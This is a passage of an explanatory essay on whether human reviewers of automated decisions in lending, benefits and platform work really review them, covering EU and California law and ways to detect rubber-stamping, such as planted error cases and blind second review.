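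The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these conditions a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits.

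As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that deployers, the organisations using these systems, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions in these provisions. The fourth, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent because the law regulates conduct, not motives. They also point out that the list in Article 14 covers understanding a system's output but does not mention its input. This omission is significant for a loan reviewer because a wrong debt entry is an input error.

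Laws rarely name a psychological bias. But making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, as the flight simulator experiment suggested. Sterz and colleagues object that it is only one of many relevant problems, including exhaustion and lack of motivation. A bank could also show its staff a slide about automation bias without changing their workload.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation.

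Article 22 gives rights to people subject to a machine's decision, while Article 14 sets a design requirement for a type of system. Article 14 applies even if a human makes the final decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a reviewer like Jonas. But it doesn't entitle an applicant to have anyone read her file.

### Approving each decision or supervising the system

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain this difference by asking what would happen if the human did nothing. If no decision could then take effect, the human's role is constitutive, which they compare to a gate. A manager who must approve every refusal has this role. If the system would carry on by default but the human could intervene, the role is corrective, like a switch. An example is a manager who has ten minutes to veto a refusal before the software sends it.

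Jonas meets the definition of a constitutive human even if he signs everything, because no refusal goes out without his sign-off. Baum and Laux conclude that the quality of a review can't be judged from the fact that the decision requires a person.

Baum and Laux regard oversight under Article 14 as a corrective role. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. The overseer may watch decisions as they happen, review them periodically to improve later ones, or set limits in advance. They argue that good supervision of this kind may protect people better than having a human approve each decision, which the wording of Article 22 seems to demand.

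Supervising the whole system can prevent some errors that signing off on individual decisions does not. Suppose software wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants, 30 of them because a database fault has turned their incomes into zeros. A supervisor who sees an unexplained jump in refusals can stop the software and repair the fault before those 30 refusals go out. A nominal reviewer who signs one refusal at a time would prevent none of them. But the supervisor will probably not find the other 20 errors, which have nothing in common, while a capable reviewer who read each file might.

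The contrast with Article 22 is also weaker in practice than its wording suggests. Regulators and courts already require meaningful involvement, so Jonas wouldn't satisfy Article 22 as they read it either. Review on request fits neither role neatly. The refusal can be issued without the reviewer, who can reverse it, like a switch, but only after it has taken effect.

One employee may have to both approve decisions and watch for faults in the system. Baum and Laux warn that people who help to run a process lose some of the distance they need to criticise it. They suggest that someone elsewhere in the organisation look at overall patterns, to make up for what the front-line employee can't see.

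### How a nominal reviewer can do harm

Several scholars think that ineffective reviewers like Jonas are worse than none, partly because the role harms the reviewers themselves.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public attention focused much more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

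Her argument needs some adjustment for Article 22, because the GDPR holds the controller responsible, not the employee, so a regulator would fine Jonas's bank. But a manager could still discipline Jonas for a scandalous refusal and publicly describe it as human error. The bank would then have less reason to examine its software.

Ben Wagner, whose research on content reviewers the Dutch data protection authority quotes, uses the term "quasi-automation" for effectively automated systems in which humans are added only as a rubber stamp. His concern is partly legal, because of the threshold effect described earlier.

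Ben Green made the broadest version of the argument in 2022, after analysing 41 policy documents from around the world. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that human oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency that might hesitate to buy unreliable software can reassure itself and its critics that an official will catch the mistakes. If officials can't, the policy helps cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. Green would therefore require agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

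This argument depends on what the agency would have done without the promise of a human reviewer. The promise did harm if the agency would otherwise have tested the software properly or rejected it, but added only false reassurance if the agency would have bought the same software anyway. Green's claim is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody can directly observe what the agency would have done.

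Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such promises "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They object in particular to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, a loop is a real circuit in which sensors send data to a controller, which directs the machine. A loan decision has no such circuit, so nobody can learn from the phrase what the human sees or can change. They recommend asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

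They support their scepticism with a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Working together produced worse results than the better of the two alone when the AI was stronger, and better results when the human was.

A better model can improve a pair's results even when the pair does worse than the model alone. Suppose a person is right 85% of the time. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the pair might reach 87%, two points better than the person alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the pair might reach 92%, three points worse than the model alone but five points better than the first pair. Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes therefore doesn't follow,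 though the review does show that adding a person doesn't guarantee improvement.

### Compared with what?

Whether a nominal reviewer is worse than none depends on what would replace the reviewer. Suppose again that a lender's software wrongly refuses 50 people. If the lender admits the decisions are automated and relies on an exception in Article 22, it must offer a review. Perhaps 10 of the 50 ask for one, and a careful employee corrects 8 of those 10 refusals.

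If the lender employs Jonas instead and says that a human decided, he corrects none of the 50 errors, and the applicants lose their right to a review unless they can expose the arrangement. A nominal reviewer is clearly worse than none here. A reviewer who caught 3 of the errors would still be worse than none, because it would take 8, or 16%, to match what the applicants had lost.

The comparison changes if the alternative is a machine with no safeguards, as may happen where no law like Article 22 applies. The lender then corrects as few errors with Jonas as without him. He may even help a little, because he might notice if the software suddenly refused everyone from one town, and he could tell a journalist. But the lender can also use his signature to deflect criticism.

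When no exception applies, Article 22 requires a real human decision, so a nominal reviewer hides a breach that would otherwise be obvious, and the applicant loses the most.

### Huq's case for a better machine

These critics mostly want organisations either to make human review real or to stop pretending that it is. Huq (2020) asks in *A Right to a Human Decision* whether people should have such a right at all. His question matters in practice because governments and institutions well beyond Europe have endorsed the right. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* calls Huq's analysis the most significant and systematic treatment of the possible justifications for the right.

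Huq begins with the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq thinks this apparent argument for giving everyone a human reviewer is misleading, because it draws attention to one error rather than all the errors a system produces.

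He argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, and that human corrections can increase the total number of mistakes. Several studies found that when probation officers overrode a risk score, predictions became less accurate. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. Some studies also found wider racial disparities.

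Another problem with review on request, according to Huq, is that people without a good case also appeal. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and reviewers can't always tell an honest story from a false one. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades their children deserved. If reviewers give in, more grades will be wrong.

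Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A score is calibrated if its probabilities match outcomes on average, so that about 90 of every 100 borrowers given a 90% chance of repaying do repay. The right Huq proposes also includes due process, privacy and equality. He would exclude machines from ethical judgements and from tasks with no good measure of success. Within those limits, he would fund testing and repairing the system, which helps everyone, before funding individual reviews.

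### When appeals reduce errors

To illustrate Huq's argument about appeals, suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50, 20 appeal, as do 40 of the 950 it refused correctly. The reviewer reverses 16 of the 20 wrong refusals under appeal.

If the reviewer also reverses 4 of the 40 correct refusals, total errors fall from 50 to 38. If the reviewer is easily persuaded and reverses 20 of them, total errors rise to 54. Review breaks even at 16 wrongful reversals, or 40% of the correct refusals.

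So the effect depends on how well reviewers can check what appellants tell them. Someone at the housing authority could use documents to establish that Catherine Taylor was not the person in the record, and reviewers should make few false reversals in such cases. They have much less to check when an applicant only insists that she will repay. Huq's evidence comes largely from such predictions, so it supports restricting overrides that are based on a reviewer's impression of someone, but makes a weaker case against letting people correct their files.

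The sentencing example is also less clear than it looks, because greater differences between judges don't prove that more sentences were wrong, as Huq acknowledges in a footnote. Whether a sentence is wrong depends on the purpose of sentencing.

Calibration protects individuals less than the term suggests. If OQ's score of 85.96% was perfectly calibrated, about 86 of every 100 people with that score would have met their commitments. A lender that refused them all would have turned away 86 good customers to avoid 14 bad ones, even though the score was accurate. Accuracy can't settle whether to refuse people at that level, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

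A system can also be well calibrated overall yet rely on a false entry about one person. Huq replies that a single error doesn't prove a wrong, just as criminal courts accept that the reasonable doubt standard will lead to some wrongful convictions. But criminal courts also let convicted people appeal. Huq concedes that individual complaints can also reveal faults in the system. OQ's complaint, for example, led to a ruling on credit scoring throughout the EU.

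### What accuracy cannot replace

Some arguments for a right to a human decision would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes. Each supports a different kind of human role.

One argument for human review is that people must be able to contest a decision, which Lazcoz and de Hert argue requires a person to hear the challenge. Huq answers that many decisions follow fixed rules, so new facts from the applicant would make no difference. If the income limit is €2,000 a month, an applicant's hopes for next year are irrelevant. But new facts do matter when the data are wrong, for example if she earned €1,900 and the record shows €2,900. Software could recalculate the result once someone had corrected the figure, but a person may need to decide whether her payslip or the record is right. This argument justifies a capable reviewer for people who object, but it doesn't require one for every file.

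Another reason to require a human decision is that someone must answer for it. Huq responds that a machine's reasons do come from people, who set them when they chose its data and aims. Coded reasons may even be harder to manipulate afterwards than a judge's. But an applicant who asks why the bank applied those reasons to her needs an answer now, from someone who can be held to it. Tracing shows who this could be. A senior manager who understands the scoring system and accepts responsibility for it can answer for its refusals better than Jonas can, even without having approved any of them. The need for someone to answer is therefore a reason to have a responsible supervisor, but it is a poor reason to require a signature on each decision.

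Dignity might require a human decision-maker in every case, but Huq doubts that people always find human judgement more respectful. An overworked official who questions a benefit claimant about her private life can be more humiliating than a form. He suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than a taste, which later generations may not share. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that human contact is kind, but it doesn't refute the view that a person should have some say in how others define her, which has little to do with how pleasant the procedure feels.

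The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offered a more specific reason in 2019, which they call role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should also be subject to judgment. A juror could one day be a defendant and knows what a conviction would mean. A machine can't be a defendant, so they think its verdict lacks something even when it is correct.

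The argument is strongest for criminal trials, where citizens judge each other on behalf of the state, and weaker for lending. Bank employees may apply for loans themselves, but many commercial decisions affect people whose situation the decision-maker will never share, and few would call those decisions illegitimate for that reason. Role-reversibility also doesn't justify a nominal reviewer. Jonas could be refused a loan one day, but this makes no difference to the applicants whose refusals he signs, because he hasn't judged their cases.

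## How rubber-stamping can be detected and prevented

### Why the override rate misleads

Organisations tend to measure reviewers by their override rate because they can read it from their records. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, 500 of them wrong, and two reviewers, Mara and Felix, each check the whole set. Each changes 200 decisions, an override rate of 2%. Mara changes only wrong decisions. Felix picks his 200 at random, so he corrects only about 10 errors and reverses about 190 correct decisions.

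| | No reviewer | Mara | Felix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 200 | 10 |
| Error-catch rate | 0% | 40% | 2% |
| Correct decisions reversed | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| Wrong decisions left at the end | 500 | 300 | 680 |

Felix does more harm than a reviewer who approves every case, but his override rate is the same as Mara's. If regulators accepted a 2% override rate as proof of real review, employers could satisfy them by telling staff to override a few decisions a week.

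The override rate is more informative when we also know how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software built and tested by AI, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This argument holds only over enough cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors, in which case a careful reviewer would override nothing. For a batch of 500, the chance is below 1%.

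Error rates can also be hard to define. In Catalonia, officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The system doesn't display the 18% figure, so the officials probably don't know it. These figures are weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than they seem. The other 82% are not necessarily errors, because a high-risk label can be reasonable for someone who never reoffends if people with that label reoffend more often than other prisoners. The 3.2% also covers all assessments, including the low-risk ones.

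### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch errors is to plant cases with known errors among the real ones. A benefits office could copy an old file under an invented name, insert a payslip that belongs to someone else, and put the software's wrong refusal in a reviewer's queue. It would then record whether the reviewer stopped the refusal.

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to images of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Real threats are so rare that without the added images screeners would almost never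 find one or learn how well they were doing, and reviewers of a good automated system have the same problem with its errors.

The test fails if reviewers can recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from one airport. The screeners found that 34% either had visual flaws, such as an object that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The average hit rate at that airport was 88%, but some of those hits may have come from spotting a fake image rather than a weapon. In an office, a planted file might stand out because it has no earlier correspondence.

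Reviewers can also inflate their score by objecting to everything, just as a screener who flagged every bag would have a hit rate of 100%. An office therefore needs to plant correct decisions that look suspicious and count how many the reviewer wrongly reverses. It also needs to plant enough cases to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%.

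Few organisations publish results like these. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws to test the people who check the work of AI agents at leading AI companies, and reports that nobody has yet published such a test of those reviewers.

### Blind second review

Planted cases test only for errors that somebody thought of. To find others, an organisation can take a random sample of finished cases, hide the system's output and the reviewer's decision, and have another person decide them again.

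The second reviewer also makes mistakes, so a disagreement in the sample doesn't always mean the system was wrong. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions above, so that about 50 outputs are wrong. A second reviewer who is right 90% of the time will disagree with the system in 45 of those cases, but also in 95 of the 950 correct ones. The system is wrong in fewer than a third of these 140 disagreements, so somebody has to investigate them all, if necessary by contacting the applicant.

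A manager can influence the result of a second review by choosing easy files or by leaving a draft refusal letter in the folder. An outside auditor who draws the sample from the complete records can prevent much of this. But even an honest second reviewer will miss an error if the file contains a false record that misleads everyone who reads it.

### Review times and outcomes

Time per file is easy to record, and it can show that a real review was impossible. The AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority, gives the example of someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each day, which works out at 21 pages a minute. But reviewers can easily fake a minimum time by leaving files open, as the Utah judges' records suggested. A record of which documents they opened, and in what order, is harder to fake, though they can still click through the documents without reading them.

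An organisation can also compare outcomes with and without the reviewer. It saves the system's original output for each case, waits until the right answer is known, and counts the errors in the original outputs and in the final decisions. For Mara, the count would be 500 errors in the original outputs and 300 in the final decisions. Nobody has to go without a review, because the saved outputs show what the system would have done alone.

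When a lender refuses a loan, however, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers have partly overcome this problem in other fields. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges deciding on bail, although Sargeant and colleagues cite their research as evidence that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so an average for the whole court would have hidden its best reviewers.

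Organisations can game this comparison by choosing a convenient outcome to measure. A fall in complaints is a common choice, although many wronged people never complain. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining statistics with a close reading of individual cases.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Measurement shows whether reviewers catch errors, and the design of their work affects how many they catch. One promising change is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Officials who use systems like RisCanvi usually see the machine's assessment first, then click one button to validate it or another to modify it.

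Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments on whether it matters if people see an AI system's assessment before or after making their own judgment. In one of them, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether the defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI system gave a correct assessment in the first two cases and a wrong one in the third. Half the participants saw the system's assessment before making their judgment, and the rest saw it afterwards. Across the experiments, wrong assessments reduced participants' accuracy, particularly when participants saw them first.

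The likely explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the first figure they see and adjust too little. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists' estimates shifted towards the system's predictions, and shifted more under time pressure. Offices with heavy caseloads therefore have a lot to gain from having reviewers decide before they see the system's output, but they also have the least time for it, because a reviewer who decides first has to read the file.

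*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), a mathematical model of different ways to use AI advice, assumes that anchoring affects only people who see the recommendation first. But a reviewer who has decided independently can still give in when the system disagrees. The office could at least detect this, because its records would show how often reviewers gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one.

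Reviewers can defeat the procedure by entering "refuse" every time without reading anything. This would be a good guess if the system refuses most applicants, but planted cases would expose it.

### Prompts that force reflection

Software can also interrupt reviewers to make them think. Designers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and they resemble the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" long used in medicine and aviation.

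The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analysed the answers of 199 people. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

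| Share who identified the right ingredient | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 27% |

Forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy that participants lost by seeing wrong suggestions. With a forcing function, participants still followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% without one. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

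Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A manager who chose software by asking staff which version they preferred could therefore end up with the one that encouraged the most rubber-stamping. They also found that forcing functions were more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought than to those who don't.

Later results are less encouraging. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested other interventions on 400 people who answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. Some saw a warning to verify the advice, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and some received reasoning without a direct answer. These interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice,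 but generally on good advice too. Only the warning helped people tell good advice from wrong advice, and only on the reasoning questions.

Prompting reviewers to be sceptical of every output can do harm when the system is accurate. Suppose a prompt leads reviewers to reverse half of all wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, 1,000 cases contain 200 errors, and reviewers correct 100 of them but introduce 40 new ones. If it is right 97% of the time, they correct 15 of 30 errors and introduce about 49. A prompt that worked well for an old system could therefore make decisions worse after an upgrade.

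### Reasons for agreeing

The Home Office's immigration tool lets caseworkers accept its recommendation without giving a reason. Requiring a reason for every decision would remove that shortcut. Sargeant and colleagues think this requirement is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but say researchers still need to find out which kinds of documentation improve decisions.

Reviewers given a blank box for reasons often write stock phrases such as "reviewed and agreed", and a language model can now write a different plausible paragraph for every file. A better form requires a detail the reviewer could know only from the case, such as which document confirmed the applicant's income. An auditor can then check the answer against that document. This takes longer, and reviewers with 3.5 minutes per case would soon start using stock phrases again.

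### Extra attention for uncertain cases

Reviewers who can't read every file can concentrate on those with the least certain predictions. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Selective abstention withholds uncertain predictions, so the reviewer decides without them. Selective friction shows them with a yellow flag warning that they are uncertain.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives an applicant a probability *p* of repaying, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when the model is certain and reaches 1 when *p* is 50%. A lender that flagged predictions with an entropy above 0.8 would flag applicants whose probability of repaying is between about 24% and 76%.

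Reviewing only the decisions flagged as uncertain could save a lot of time. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are flagged, and these contain 250 of the 500 errors. Reading each flagged file for 20 minutes takes about 333 hours, compared with 3,333 hours for all the files. But if reviewers approve the other 9,000 unread, they can catch at most half of the errors. For example, a model can be very confident about an applicant because it has someone else's debts on file, and that case wouldn't be flagged.

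Flags can also disadvantage the people they are meant to help. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in a model's data, so members of those groups are flagged more often. A cautious loan officer may treat the flag as a reason to refuse an applicant whom the model would have accepted. Sargeant and colleagues still prefer friction to abstention on legal grounds, because the reviewer keeps the prediction and every applicant goes through the same process. They leave open whether friction improves decisions.

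They also warn that if the review is perfunctory, friction becomes a "compliance device", because the flag makes the process look thoughtful and helps the lender argue that a human was meaningfully involved. Wisconsin's experience gives some reason for concern. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing if it came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues think the warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, since judges can do little to evaluate the tool and have already seen the score.

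### Making the controller prove the review

Organisations have little reason to adopt any of these measures if courts accept a description of their procedure as sufficient. Uber won in Amsterdam in 2021 with such a description but lost on appeal, when the judges wanted evidence of what its staff had done. A legal rule could require courts to presume that a decision was solely automated unless the controller proves otherwise. Germany's Federal Court of Justice already applies a similar presumption to the influence of credit scores.

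This would be hard on a small employer that reviews applications carefully but keeps poor records. However, only the employer can create those records. The immediate consequence of losing is also modest if the employer could lawfully have automated the decision, because it owes the applicant only an explanation and a review. The consequence is more serious if no exception to the ban applies, because the decision was then unlawful.

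The controller should have to prove that the reviewer influenced the decision, not merely that she was present. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court looked at how strongly a score influenced banks, and courts can ask the same about a reviewer. They could ask what she considered that the system had not, and what would have led her to a different result. They should not use override rates as a shortcut, because Felix would pass that test. Results from planted cases and the record of the individual case are much better evidence.

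### Records for applicants and auditors

A useful log records the system's output and its uncertainty, the reviewer's first judgement, the documents the reviewer opened, the final decision and the reasons for it. An applicant needs the entries for her own case, while an auditor needs the whole log, because a single quick approval may be innocent but 10,000 indicate rubber-stamping.

In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU Court of Justice held that people can find out when and for what purpose an organisation's staff consulted their data, though usually not who did so. An applicant refused by a bank could use that ruling to ask whether anyone opened her file before the refusal. If the bank has no record that anyone did, she has a good argument that the decision was solely automated.

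Logs also record how employees work, so an employer could use them to punish slow reviewers. That would increase the pressure to approve cases quickly, so the employer should keep audit records separate from those it uses to set targets.

### Evidence before the system starts

Ben Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show that its planned form of human oversight has empirical support. The public would then have to approve these justifications through a democratic process.

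For a benefits system, the agency could give its caseworkers several hundred old files with known errors and measure how many of the errors they catch at the planned case load. If they caught 5%, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard. Under Green's proposal, the agency would find this weakness before anyone suffered a wrong decision.

But caseworkers in a trial know that someone is watching and haven't yet spent months approving correct outputs. They will probably do better than in routine work, so the agency would need to repeat the test after launch. Public approval would also be slow for the many small tools agencies use, and legislators, like the reviewers, may not have enough time to study the evidence.

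### The Platform Work Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, turns several of these ideas into duties for companies such as Uber. It applies to decisions that automated systems "take or support", so a platform can't escape it by having a person sign off on them.

Platforms must have enough staff to oversee the effects of these decisions. The overseers need competence, training and authority, including the power to override the system. Employers may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for this work. This protection addresses the fear of blame that makes confirming an output the safer choice. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how the decisions affect workers.

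The directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22, it makes no exception for contract or consent. But it does not say how carefully that person must look at the case. Its rules on training and protection mention the people who oversee and evaluate the system, but do not expressly include the person who signs a suspension. A court could read the provisions together. If it didn't, a platform might comply by employing someone like Jonas, the loan reviewer who signs every refusal.

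Other provisions make this harder to get away with. The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and can discuss it with a competent contact person. A worker who asks for a review must get a substantiated written reply within two weeks. The article is headed "Human review", although its text does not explicitly require a person to carry out the review. Courts can order platforms to disclose evidence, including confidential material, and fines can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

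The directive shifts the burden of proof to the platform on two matters. The platform must disprove an employment relationship once the facts indicate that it directs and controls the worker, and it must justify a dismissal that looks like retaliation for using these rights. The directive has no equivalent rule on whether a human really made the decision, so drivers like those who sued Uber would still have to rely on a judge to demand the evidence.

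Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had completed consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported the day before the deadline that France was still drafting its law. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had recently needed to ask the government for a draft bill, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

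On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). The directive bars governments from using it as grounds for lowering protection.

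The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. A driver in Berlin whose account Uber closes this month still has to rely on Article 22 and existing German law. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them are in countries that missed the deadline.

### California's rules

California's privacy agency has included a test for the human reviewer in its regulations on automated decisions. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and healthcare, if technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

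A business falls outside these rules only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Jonas would meet none of these conditions. This test is more specific than "meaningful", but it doesn't require the business to measure whether its reviewers catch errors.

Businesses covered by the rules must notify people in advance, explain the decision process on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies if people can appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision, but few people appeal. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision. The agency dropped that provision, which restored much of the incentive to add a human reviewer.

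A separate California law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has applied to health insurers since January 2025. It bars algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that the care is medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified health professional must make that decision, considering the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. State regulators may inspect the software.

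Cigna's batch denials would be hard to defend under this law, because a doctor who signs 50 denials at a time without opening a file can't have considered each patient's history. But Cigna's critics said the company was already breaking an older California rule that required a thorough review. The new law sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to test their reviewers, so its effect will depend on whether regulators ask for the records.

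### Enforcement so far

The Platform Work Directive and California's privacy regulations are too new to have produced much enforcement. Under older law, regulators have had the most success against companies that had no reviewer at all, as when the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million. In November 2024 Italy's authority fined Foodinho a further €5 million, after an inquiry that began when the company sent an automatic deactivation message to a rider who had died in a road accident.

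A company that uses nominal reviewers is harder to prosecute because it can produce a name and a signature. The 2023 Amsterdam judgment against Uber remains the clearest example of a court examining whether the review behind them was real. A group of drivers needed several years and an appeal to get that judgment, which is a good reason to give regulators the power to run planted cases and blind reviews themselves.

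### The cost of real review

Companies can reasonably object that all this costs money. In the office described earlier, reading every file properly could take 29 reviewers instead of five, and much of the work would confirm decisions that were already right. A lender might respond by raising its prices or stopping small loans.

Testing whether review works takes much less time than reviewing everything. If the same office did blind reviews of 300 random files a month, at 20 minutes each, it would need 100 hours, less than one full-time employee's monthly hours. If 5% of outputs were wrong, the sample would contain about 15 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the system's error rate but too few to judge the reviewers. The office would therefore also need planted cases.

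When money for review is limited, how an organisation divides it also matters. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged and corrected 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised that number to 24. If reviewers corrected every real error flagged, the figures rose to 21 and 27. Although these results are simulated, they suggest that organisations should keep checking some of the cases their software does not flag.

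If the tests show that reviewers catch almost nothing, the organisation is wasting the money it spends on them. It can give them more time and information or, where the law permits, automate the decisions openly and have the same staff handle objections. Where the law requires a human decision, legislators have already accepted that it will cost more than having someone sign off on the machine's output. An organisation that can't afford to review 12,000 machine decisions a month can reduce the number the machine makes.
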